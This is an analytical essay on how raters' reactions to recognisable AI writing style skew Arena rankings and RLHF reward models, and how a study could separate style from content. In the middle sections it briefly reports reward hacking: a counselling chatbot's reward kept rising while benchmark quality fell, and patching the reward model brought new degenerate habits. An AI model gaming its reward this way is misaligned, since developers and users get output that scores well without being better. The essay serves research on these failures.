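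If voters grew tired of particular habits, models with more of those habits should have dropped in the ranking. The limit of 1.9 points on the stronger model's share is a shift of about 0.09 in log odds, well below the 0.28 that authorship labels produced among people in the Queneau experiment. But the stronger model isn't always the more recognisable one, and its losses in some pairs could offset its gains in others. The result is therefore evidence against a growing distaste that hurt mainly the stronger models, but not against one that hurt all models about equally.

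The rise also looks similar across different models. In log odds, it was about 0.12 a month both for models with published weights and for the dated OpenAI and Anthropic models. It was larger in percentage points for the models with published weights, but voters had rejected those more often to begin with. This is only weak evidence of a general change in standards, because nobody has measured how recognisable each group's answers were.

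Rejections rose in all seven of the most common prompt languages, by between 1.52 points a month in Japanese and 3.75 in Korean. Irritation with English words such as "delve" can't explain a rise in all seven, though irritation with headings and bullet points might.

A separate analysis suggests that voters discount what two answers have in common. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found that votes between two versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the models' overall scores implied, so a predicted win rate of 70% became 76%. The effect tended to be stronger the more alike two models' answers were in wording and formatting. The researchers attribute this to people comparing near-copies on the few details that differ. If so, a stylistic signature that both answers share would have little influence on which one wins, however much the voter dislikes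 it.

LMArena released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025, including the answers and the "both are bad" votes. Researchers could use this data to test whether voters reject both answers more often when both have a strong AI signature. Even if they do, the signature may not be the cause, because weak answers might have more of it.

### How style control works

Arena's adjustment for length and formatting began in August 2024, when the site's operator, a research organisation called LMSYS, wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) extended the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength β, with four measures of style:

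log odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms are the differences between the answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each γ is the weight that the regression gives to that difference. To calculate a difference, LMSYS divided it by the two answers' total. For length, this is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

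Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS then rescaled the four measures to make their weights comparable. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the weights together, and the strengths give the adjusted ranking.

Length mattered most, with a weight of 0.249. A one-unit increase in the rescaled measure raised the odds of winning by about 28%. The weights for lists, headings and bold type were 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019, which correspond to increases of 2% to 3% each. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because longer answers contain more lists. Each weight depends on which other features are in the regression, so the weight for lists doesn't show how much voters care about lists as such.

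Some models moved a long way once LMSYS controlled for all four features:

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1st to 1st | 1st to 1st |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6th to 4th | 2nd to 1st |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16th to 10th | 14th to 7th |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6th to 11th | 4th to 11th |
| Grok-2-mini | 6th to 18th | 5th to 13th |

LMSYS warned against reading the new order as the models' true quality with the effects of style removed, because the analysis is observational. An answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better. If so, part of the weight on length reflects quality, and the adjustment unfairly lowers the scores of models that give such answers.

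### What Arena does now

The site changed its name from Chatbot Arena to LMArena and then to Arena. It publishes rankings with and without style control for text, images that users upload, web search and documents. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the answer to the features that style control could account for.

The same adjustment does not suit every task. In August 2025, Arena made the plain Bradley–Terry model the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

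In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from some ordinary conversations with one chatbot that it turns into battles between two randomly chosen models. It counts only votes that pick a winner, so these battles add no "both are bad" votes to the data. Anyone repeating the study by Chen and colleagues on recent data would have to analyse these battles separately, or such votes would seem to become rarer.

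Arena also found two biases in the new votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a regression term for each. The second bias may arise because people prefer a style they have got used to, or because models do better when continuing a conversation that a related model began, as LMArena had observed with Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The added term removes this advantage from the rankings but doesn't show which explanation is right.

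### Why style control can't isolate a source penalty

Like the earlier result for bold type on Compar:IA, a style weight γ measures only the combined term τ − λk − η in the formula for choosing between texts, plus the effect of any quality that accompanies the feature. Here k is how much the feature raises the voter's belief that AI wrote the text, and η is the effect of trying to please the requester. One voter might mildly like lists and not care who wrote them (τ = 0.10, λ = 0). Another might like lists much more (τ = 0.40) but also take them as a sign of AI and mark the answer down for it (λk = 0.30). If neither is trying to please the requester (η = 0), both have a weight of 0.10, so they vote the same way on average and collecting more votes would not tell them apart.

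The regression doesn't show whether Arena voters keep in mind that AI wrote both answers. If they do, the weight reflects taste rather than suspicion that an answer is AI-written. But someone absorbed in comparing two cover letters may well reward the one that seems more human.

Changes in the weights over time are a little more informative. If voters had been tiring of long answers and heavy formatting, the weights on those features should have fallen. LMArena found them fairly stable in its 2025 data, but that analysis covered only a little over three months. The weights could also have stayed stable because voters came to like lists more for their own sake while increasingly disliking them as a sign of AI.

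Many signs of AI text aren't among the features. The original four don't include em dashes, stock phrases or "not X, but Y". If voters dislike phrases a model often uses, much of that dislike will lower the model's β, and the drop will look the same as one caused by worse answers.

Style control also can't detect a dislike that applies equally to both answers, though such a dislike might have increased "both are bad" votes. Each z term is a difference between the two answers, so if they have the same length and the same number of headings, lists and bold passages, all four terms are zero, even if the voter is tired of headings.

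## What a penalty on style does to a reward model

Arena's style control has separate terms for some stylistic features, but the reward models used in RLHF usually don't. They predict raters' choices from the text alone, so any reaction against AI style becomes part of the score for the whole answer.

### One comparison

Suppose text A is better than text B by 0.5 in log odds. If raters care only about content, A wins σ(0.5), or 62% of the time. Now suppose A is full of em dashes and stock phrases, so raters are 90% sure that an AI wrote it but only 30% sure about B. With a source penalty λ of 1.2, the log odds of choosing A are

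0.5 − 1.2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = −0.22

and A wins 45% of the time. The better text now loses.

A penalty of 1.2 is larger than the 0.3 to 0.8 found in the labelling experiments. A penalty in that range would leave A with just over 50% to 58% of the votes, and would reverse smaller leads.

The reward model never sees what raters believe about the source. It just fits the gap between the two rewards to the log odds of their choices, −0.22. Over many pairs, the stylistic signature predicts which good answers lose votes. If A has one unit more of it than B, and each unit raises source belief by 0.6 (the k of the earlier formula), the log odds for any pair are Δq − 0.72Δs. The reward that fits them is

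R = q − 0.72s

The weight on the signature, s, is negative even though no rater in this example dislikes em dashes in themselves. This result assumes that the reward model can measure quality, q, and that quality and signature vary separately in the data.

### Removing the markers

A language model trained on this reward can increase it by improving its content or by removing the signature. Removing one unit of signature from A without correcting any factual mistakes adds 0.72 to its reward, which is more than the difference in quality between A and B.

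Developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the ideal result, in which training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(ΔR/c), where c is the strength of that limit. Suppose a model starts out writing 90% of its answers with the markers and 10% with the same content but no markers. With c = 0.5, the marked share falls to 68%. With c = 0.1, it falls below 1% and the average reward rises by about 0.64, although the quality of the content does not change.

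In real training runs, though, a model that loses one habit can pick up another. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot against a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising while scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%.

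The researchers then tried to fix the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the bad habits they had catalogued and the rejected one had at least one. Training against the new reward model produced the same rise and fall, with mostly different habits. Software labelled the extra pairs, so this wasn't a test of penalties from human raters, but it suggests that training a reward model to penalise a list of markers doesn't by itself protect the content.

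A model trained to avoid AI style can also overshoot human norms. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a story-writing model trained on grading criteria that an AI had tuned to favour published authors over AI prose, with an instruction to avoid "superficial tells". The model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, on a scale where human writing scores 10, and the researchers preferred its stories to the untrained model's in 19 of 20 blind comparisons. But its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human texts, and it went from using too few semicolons to using too many. An extra reward for matching human sentence statistics corrected most of this without lowering the score.

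### Words that raters may once have rewarded

Some habits that people now recognise as AI-generated may come from earlier raters who liked them. Freeburg hypothesises that this is true of em dashes. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested the idea for vocabulary in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

They first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, only one of them trained on human preferences, continue 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The preference-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The two versions also differ in other training, so this comparison alone can't show that preferences were the cause.

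Next, the researchers had the trained Llama write hundreds of versions of the same abstracts and made 30 pairs of similar length. One abstract in each pair had many of the words the trained model favoured, and the other had few. They left out "delve" and 20 other notorious words because a backlash against such words had already begun. They then asked 400 people on Prolific which abstract they preferred, recruiting from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines because AI companies often hire annotators in the Global South.

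After Juzek and Ward dropped people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, 213 participants and 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats the ratings as independent. They aren't, because each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 ratings. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the result only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, so it could be due to chance.

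Participants chose the abstract with more favoured words 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced" and 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and suggest that the word may have stuck out. That would fit raters who like a polished word until they recognise it as a sign of AI text. The result also poses a problem for the main theory, that annotators' preferences increased the use of these words, because "nuanced" grew most in use during training. Those preferences can explain its growth only if the original annotators felt differently about the word from these participants.

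A small preference in the training data could still have a large effect, because reward models can exaggerate it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train several reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then made new pairs that differed mainly in jargon, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of them. Across five features, including length and flattery, more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

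*WorldPM* (2025) also found that preference models rely on style more than human choices justify, but less so as the models and datasets grow. Both studies mostly concern features that raters seemed to like in the training data. No one has tested whether reward models exaggerate dislikes in the same way, though the mathematics treats likes and dislikes the same.

### Raters who disagree

So far every rater has applied the same penalty. Suppose instead that 60% of raters like a marker and 40% penalise it. The marker raises the log odds of choosing an answer by 0.4 for the first group and lowers them by 1.0 for the second. The two answers being compared have equal content, and only one has the marker.

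| Raters | Effect in log odds | Share choosing the marked answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% who like the marker | +0.4 | 60% |
| 40% who penalise it | −1.0 | 27% |
| Everyone together | −0.13 | 47% |

The pooled share is 0.6 × 0.599 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 0.467. A reward model fitted to these votes gives the marker a weight of −0.13, which matches neither group's preference. Training a language model against this reward model removes the marker, although most raters like it.

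With these strengths of preference, the reward model's weight on the marker turns negative once about 30% of raters penalise it. A minority of raters who learn to recognise AI-generated text could therefore reverse what the developer trains for, even if the other 70% keep the same preferences.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the general problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that, when there is hidden context, an ordinary reward model ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. This can differ from ranking by average strength of preference. If 80% of raters liked a marker by 1.0 and 20% disliked it by 5.0, the average would be −0.2, but an answer with the marker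 would still win 59% of the votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that raters can have an incentive to misreport. In the first example, the 40% who penalise the marker could reject every marked answer, even when they think it is slightly better, which would lower the marker's weight from −0.13 to −0.58. As a partial remedy, the researchers train models that estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range instead of being hidden in a single score.

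### Why more data doesn't remove a shared error

Collecting more votes helps when raters misread or misclick independently and equally often in each direction, because their errors largely cancel. If two answers are equally good, each one's expected share of the vote is 50%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 independent votes and 0.16 for 100,000.

A shared error doesn't cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the pooled choice rate as

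p = p₀ + fδ

where p₀ is the rate without the error, f is the fraction of judgments it affects and δ is how far it moves them. If suspicion of AI affects 20% of judgments and lowers the marked answer's chances by 15 points in each, its share falls from 50% to 47%. That is a change of about 0.12 in log odds. A hundred times as many votes would only measure the 47% more precisely.

Raters' choices may also be correlated if they work for the same contractor, follow the same guidelines and read the same complaints about AI prose. In an example by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, so the standard error rises from 1.6 points to about 7. A shared penalty is a separate problem because it moves the estimate in one direction even if every rater works alone. Nobody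 has measured the correlation among RLHF annotators directly.

Accuracy, the usual check on a reward model, is a poor way to find either problem. Wu swapped the preferred and rejected answers in randomly chosen training pairs. Depending on the reward model, swapping between a sixth and a third of the pairs halved the average reward gap between good and bad answers. Yet with 10% swapped, one model's accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 points.

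The effect of errors also depends on which pairs they affect. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the same model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the clearest pairs. A source penalty also mainly reverses close calls. In the example above, if A has one more unit of signature, the penalty reverses the majority only when A's lead in content is below 0.72. Accuracy is even less useful if the same raters labelled the test pairs, because a reward model that has learned the penalty will predict their votes better.

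### Tired raters and preferences made on the spot

Two papers from 2026 question whether a rater has one stable preference to measure. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions change what raters reward, an effect they call rater state shift. They suspect that raters under lasting strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation.

The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It has no data on preference raters, and its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who do related work. One prediction is that raters come to like validating answers more as they see more distressing material. The authors would count stable preferences over time, after controlling for the topic, the model and the guidelines, as evidence against the hypothesis.

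Raters' weariness with AI prose could have a similar effect, and a developer could look for it with much the same records. If raters tire of reading AI text, they should vote against the signature more often later in a session or over months on the job. The developer couldn't tell from this drift whether raters' taste or their suspicion had changed.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often construct a preference when asked for one, and sometimes have none at all. In one dataset, an annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" answered by an offer of help, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When annotators scored two nearly identical items, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases.

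Some of these inconsistencies weren't random. In a second dataset, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer therefore can't assume that inconsistency averages out. The less consistent annotators may really have been more lenient, so these results don't show that the consistent ones were right.

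Neither dataset measured reactions to AI style, but the argument applies there too. A rater with no real preference between two decent answers still has to choose one, and a rater who has learned to spot AI text can reject the one that sounds like ChatGPT. A preference formed this way may depend on the wording of the question or on what the rater had just read. Wu's participants did not hold their preferences firmly either, as they mostly failed to notice when the experimenter swapped their choice.

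Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a preference that changes with context can still be worth training on. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts plausibly has a weak preference for it. Training on choices becomes a problem when they depend on something the developer doesn't want the model to learn, such as the order of the answers.

### When penalising style is right

If a developer wants accurate and helpful answers, the source penalty is an error. A tax calculation is no less correct because the rater notices an em dash in it. A reward of q − 0.72s scores a worse answer higher whenever it gains more from lacking markers than it loses for its mistakes.

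But developers also want people to like reading the answers, so a dislike of the style is part of what they are trying to measure. Baldo and colleagues point out that opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but opening most replies that way is a problem. A rater who has seen only one pair can't notice this, but someone who has read thousands of answers can. Experienced raters may therefore judge repetition better *because* they recognise it.

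Baldo and colleagues also show that penalising style needn't harm content. In their main experiment, an AI monitored training for new bad habits and updated a list of penalties as it found them. The counselling chatbot finished with a benchmark score of 3.80, compared with 3.37 without the penalties. The largest gain was, unsurprisingly, on a scale for natural, unformulaic replies, but scores for clinical accuracy and the other three scales also improved. AI judges gave all these scores, so patients might not agree with them.

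Even then, the developer has to decide whose dislike counts. Juzek and Ward note that much of the criticism of words like "delve" comes from the Global North, while many of the annotators live in the Global South. Critics also disagree with each other. *SlopBench* (2026) cites a study in which pairs of annotators agreed, at best, only slightly more often than chance on which texts were "slop", a common insult for low-quality AI writing.

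The source penalty has a possible defence of its own. People who know they are talking to a chatbot have little reason to want answers that seem human. Someone who asks it for a cover letter does, because an employer who recognises the style may think less of the applicant. For that user, avoiding the signature is part of being helpful. (Employers might reasonably object.)

The last argument for penalising AI style is that it is evidence of low effort. A teacher who sees stock phrases in an essay may suspect that the student didn't check the facts, and may well be right. But AI style is weaker evidence that the text itself is bad. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared people's slop labels with the scores of a model trained to judge writing quality. The correlation was 0.25 for news articles and 0.15 for question-answering texts. It rose to 0.48 for news when the researchers counted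 the flagged passages, so a text with many of them may well be worse.

But if the style does predict careless content, a reader who can't check every fact is sensible to trust the text less. Training on that reader's votes is still a mistake, because the model can remove the stock phrases and keep the false claims, and readers can then no longer use the style to spot careless text. This problem doesn't arise when readers dislike the style itself, since removing the phrases gives them what they wanted.

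### Evaluation and training data

The table applies the same penalty of 1.2 to different comparisons. Text A is always better by 0.5.

| Comparison | Belief that AI wrote A | Belief that AI wrote B | A's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI text against human text | 0.9 | 0.3 | 45% |
| Two AI answers, A slightly more recognisable | 0.9 | 0.8 | 59% |
| Two AI answers, rater certain about both | 1 | 1 | 62% |

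A source penalty distorts a single human-versus-AI comparison far more. It can reverse the result, so a study might report that people write better than a model when its raters found the model's content better. Another researcher can correct that wrong conclusion with a better study.

When raters compare two AI answers, the better one still wins, but the developer then trains a model on these votes. The difference between 62% and 59% is 0.12 in log odds. With c = 0.1, that would more than triple the odds that the model uses the less recognisable wording rather than the usual style for the same content, and it would do so with everyone. If raters share a taste in style, that adds to the effect even when they are certain about the source.

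The riskiest training data would include many pairs of one human text and one AI text. The AI signature separates the two almost perfectly, so a reward model can predict a large share of the votes by detecting AI text. Training on AI judges' votes might reverse the problem, strengthening the signature instead of removing it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, AI judges preferred AI-written sections of scientific papers to the human originals in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons.

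## How a study can separate style from content

If recognisably AI-generated answers are losing votes, a developer needs to know why before training on those votes. Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would show the reason, but published studies have already tried most of its parts.

### The experiment

The researchers randomly split raters into two groups. The trained group reads pairs of human and AI passages, guesses which one a person wrote and sees the right answer after each guess, as in the Czech feedback experiment. The other group spends as long on the same passages but answers questions about their subject matter and is not told who wrote them. Neither group gets a list of signs of AI writing, because a list of stock phrases and em dashes looks like a list of faults.

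Everyone then judges answers to new prompts. For each prompt, the researchers prepare four versions:

- an AI's answer with its stylistic signature
- the same answer with the signature edited out
- a person's answer
- the same answer with the signature inserted

They also make a copy of each version with planted factual errors, which gives eight versions. A rater sees one of the eight beside a fixed comparison answer for that prompt, and says which is better and then whether the better one is good enough to use. (Arena's "both are bad" button also lets voters reject both answers, but voters who press it don't say which they prefer.) No rater sees two versions of the same answer, and questions about authorship come only after the last preference.

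### What each explanation predicts

"Marked" answers are those with the signature, whoever put it there, and "flawed" answers are those with planted errors.

| Explanation | Marked against unmarked answers | What training changes | Sound against flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source penalty | Marked ones lose votes if raters suspect AI | The loss grows | Flawed ones lose equally in both groups |
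| Style taste | Marked ones lose votes, or gain them | Nothing | Flawed ones lose equally in both groups |
| Raised standard | No difference | More raters say neither answer is good enough, marked or not | Flawed ones lose equally in both groups |
| Reverse inference | No difference | Nothing in the votes | Flawed ones lose votes and later attract more "AI" guesses |

Training could make raters penalise answers they suspect an AI wrote, change their taste, or do both. Either effect would produce the same growing loss for marked answers. To tell the two apart, the researchers add a last round in which an AI wrote both answers, and they tell all the raters so. If the trained group's extra dislike of marked answers disappears in that round, it came from suspicion about the source, and if it remains, the training changed their taste.

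Training might also make people read more carefully, as the practice texts in Clark and colleagues' study seemed to. The trained group would then vote for flawed answers less often, which the developer should welcome.

The planted errors test only one kind of reverse inference. Chen and colleagues searched readers' explanations of their guesses about who wrote poems. When an explanation contained words such as "generic" or "soulless", the reader had guessed "human" only 7% of the time, compared with 90% when it praised beauty or emotion. Dull writing may therefore suggest AI more strongly than a wrong date does. A fuller study would add dull versions, though it is hard to make a text dull without also giving it some of the signature.

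Including both errors and signatures lets the researchers compare how much each affects raters' votes. If a planted error lowers the log odds of a vote by 0.8 and the signature lowers them by 0.2, raters are penalising the signature a quarter as much as the error.

### How many judgments it takes

Suppose untrained raters choose marked answers 49% of the time and unmarked ones 50% of the time, while trained raters choose them 44% and 50% of the time. The gap has grown from 1 point to 6, so training has cost marked answers 5 points. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each of the four cells (trained or untrained, marked or unmarked) needs

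n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 3,100

independent judgments, or about 12,500 in total. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80%. The 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a vote near an even split, and the 4 reflects the four cells, each of which adds its own error. These cells pool AI and human texts, both sound and flawed. Finding out whether the effect is 5 points larger for AI texts than for human ones would take four times as many judgments.

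Showing the marked and unmarked versions side by side would cut the total to about 3,100, because the study would need to compare only two percentages. But raters who see two answers that differ only in dashes and stock phrases will easily guess what the study is about. They may also give those details more weight than usual, as Arena voters seem to when they compare near-copies.

Judgments by the same person aren't independent, so a study needs more of them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction for groups of raters, which also works for repeated judgments by one rater. It multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per rater and ρ is the correlation between them. With 40 judgments each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.95, so the study needs about 37,000 judgments from 925 people. The 0.05 is a guess, and a pilot study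 would have to measure the real value. The analysis must also account for the repeated judgments, as *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* did by grouping judgments by reader when calculating margins of error.

An effect of five points may be too optimistic. Feedback in the Czech experiment raised accuracy from about 55% to 65%. If the source penalty is 0.3 to 0.8, as in the labelling experiments, marked answers would lose only about 1.5 to 4 points from that improvement, even if raters were certain of every guess. Detecting a 1.5-point effect takes about 35,000 independent judgments per cell. With a penalty of 0.3, training would have to raise accuracy to nearly 90% to produce a 5-point effect, so better training may be cheaper than more raters.

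The material also has to be short. In *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on real occupational tasks, experts took over an hour on average to grade each comparison and agreed 71% of the time. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) spent $132,400 recruiting and training annotators and collected 17,676 votes on how well models handle social situations, about $7.50 a vote. At that price, 37,000 judgments would cost about $277,000. A simple preference should be cheaper, since those annotators also scored nine dimensions and wrote comments.

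### Editing the signature without changing the content

An editor who removes the AI signature from a text may also make the text better or worse. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer AI paraphrases of scientific texts to the human originals, most strongly for clarity and excitement. An AI told to insert a signature might therefore also improve the text.

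The design already controls for part of the damage that editing causes. If editing damages every text equally, it harms the unmarked version of an AI answer as much as the marked version of a human one, so averaging the two results cancels the damage. Trained and untrained raters also see the same edits, so any damage that both groups notice equally doesn't affect the comparison between them.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed another way to cancel the side effects of editing when testing reward models. When they asked GPT-4o to change one feature of a text, it also corrected typos. So they had it rewrite each text twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original.

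To test this, the researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. When they compared the originals with single rewrites, the reward model appeared to score reviews lower for beginning with a vowel. With double rewrites, the apparent effect fell to about zero, as it should. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost roughly $60.

The method assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions. That is doubtful for a signature, since adding stock phrases can pad a text in a way that removing them doesn't reverse. Nobody has tried the method on human raters either. But Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human preferences on their edited pairs, 100 for each feature, so people can judge this kind of material.

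The researchers also need to check that the signature has gone. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, to sound like their own writing. On a software measure of style, the edited texts were still closer to AI text than to the participants' unaided writing, but the participants considered them just as representative of their style as the unaided writing. An editor's impression is therefore a poor check, and the researchers should show the edited texts to people known to recognise AI writing.

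Editing can also overcorrect. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) measured 11 stylistic markers in AI text rewritten to sound human, and found that one model, Mistral-7B, overshot the human range on several of them. To check that editing has preserved the content, a separate group can compare the original and edited versions claim by claim and reject any pair whose claims differ.

### Training that reveals the hypothesis

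People who have just spent half an hour identifying AI text will suspect that the study is about AI text, and some may vote against it to be helpful. The control group has no such clue. A third group could test whether this suspicion affects the votes. Its members guess who wrote each passage but don't learn whether they were right until the study is over, like the no-feedback group in the Czech experiment. They have as much reason as the trained group to suspect the study's purpose, but less skill at recognising AI text. If they turn against marked answers as much as the trained group does, skill isn't the cause.

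Researchers can also ask raters at the end what they thought the hypothesis was. To set limits on the demand effect, they can encourage some raters to score higher and others to score lower, as de Quidt and colleagues did. Researchers should not do the rating themselves. The only human rater in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) was one of its authors, who scored 60 pairs for fluency and relevance. The interface hid which model wrote each text, but the rater still knew the purpose of the study.

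### Raters who already recognise AI text

Training can't teach much to raters who can already recognise AI-generated text, like the experts Russell and colleagues identified. If 30% of raters are like these experts, a 5-point effect shrinks to 3.5 points and the required sample roughly doubles.

Researchers can ask raters about their AI use before assigning them to groups, then test how well they all recognise AI text in new samples after they give their last preference. The researchers can then compare the effect of training between people who often edit AI text and those who don't. They shouldn't divide raters by their score on the final test, because training affects that score and the groups would no longer be comparable.

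### What a team can do during ordinary annotation

Most teams won't run this experiment, but they can collect some of the same information while raters do their normal work.

The easiest step is to record how raters use AI. The Czech researchers asked participants how often they used it, but what raters use it for may matter more. Teams should also check whether raters use AI to do the task itself, since a rater who does so supplies the chatbot's preferences. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) ran participants' written comments through the detector Pangram in ten random batches. Pangram classified nine batches as human-written overall and one as probably AI-written.

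Asking a separate subsample of raters to guess each answer's source would show how recognisable it is without making the main raters suspicious. This design seems to have been proposed but not yet tried. Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, had the same four reviewers guess whether AI or a human wrote each of 32 research proposals and then score it. The reviewers recognised 79% of the AI proposals and 72% of the human ones, and their individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%.

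Those reviewers gave the human proposals 3.52 out of 5 on average and the AI ones 3.51. These similar scores don't rule out a source penalty, because the AI proposals could have been better and lost their advantage to the penalty. The reviewers also treated unrealistic timelines and irrelevant methods as signs of AI, so some of their guesses depended on quality. One guessed "AI" because they had already picked two humans. With a separate subsample, a team could at least compare votes on answers that strangers find easy to recognise with votes on those they find hard, and use Bang's index to check whether blinding worked.

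Scoring facts apart from style is already common. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians chose between AI answers to medical questions without knowing which model wrote them, and also scored each answer for accuracy and harmlessness. In 39.0% of about 5,200 comparisons, the preferred answer was no more accurate than the other. Nearly all of these were ties, since clinicians preferred an answer they had rated less accurate only 2.1% of the time. They therefore often had to choose based on something other than accuracy, and style could easily have decided those choices.

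The instructions can also give facts priority. In Social Arena, an answer whose analysis contains an objectively wrong inference loses that part of the comparison whatever its other merits, and annotators must point to something concrete in the text instead of just calling an answer "clearer". In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders gave writing style a separate score and could look up factual claims. But they had a better chance of winning a $10 bonus if their scores resembled other graders', which rewarded guessing what others would think.

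Even when raters score accuracy and style separately, style can still affect their accuracy scores. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive AI answers were and found that this distorted how annotators marked errors. A stricter method would give fact-checkers a plain list of each answer's claims without the original prose. None of these studies did that for its human raters.

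Having raters score the same items repeatedly would show whether their standards are drifting, much as frozen models did on Arena. The closest published practice is calibration, as in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), where participants practised on five questions with already-rated example answers before scoring 620 answers over several weeks. Calibration gives raters a similar starting point but can't show whether their standards later changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for drift in annotation records but haven't done so.

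A team could pair marked and unmarked versions of the same answers and show each rater every pair once, in a randomly chosen month, so that nobody votes from memory. The team would need about 1,600 independent judgments a month to detect a 5-point fall in votes for marked answers between two months. If new raters show the same fall as experienced ones, the rating work itself probably isn't the cause.
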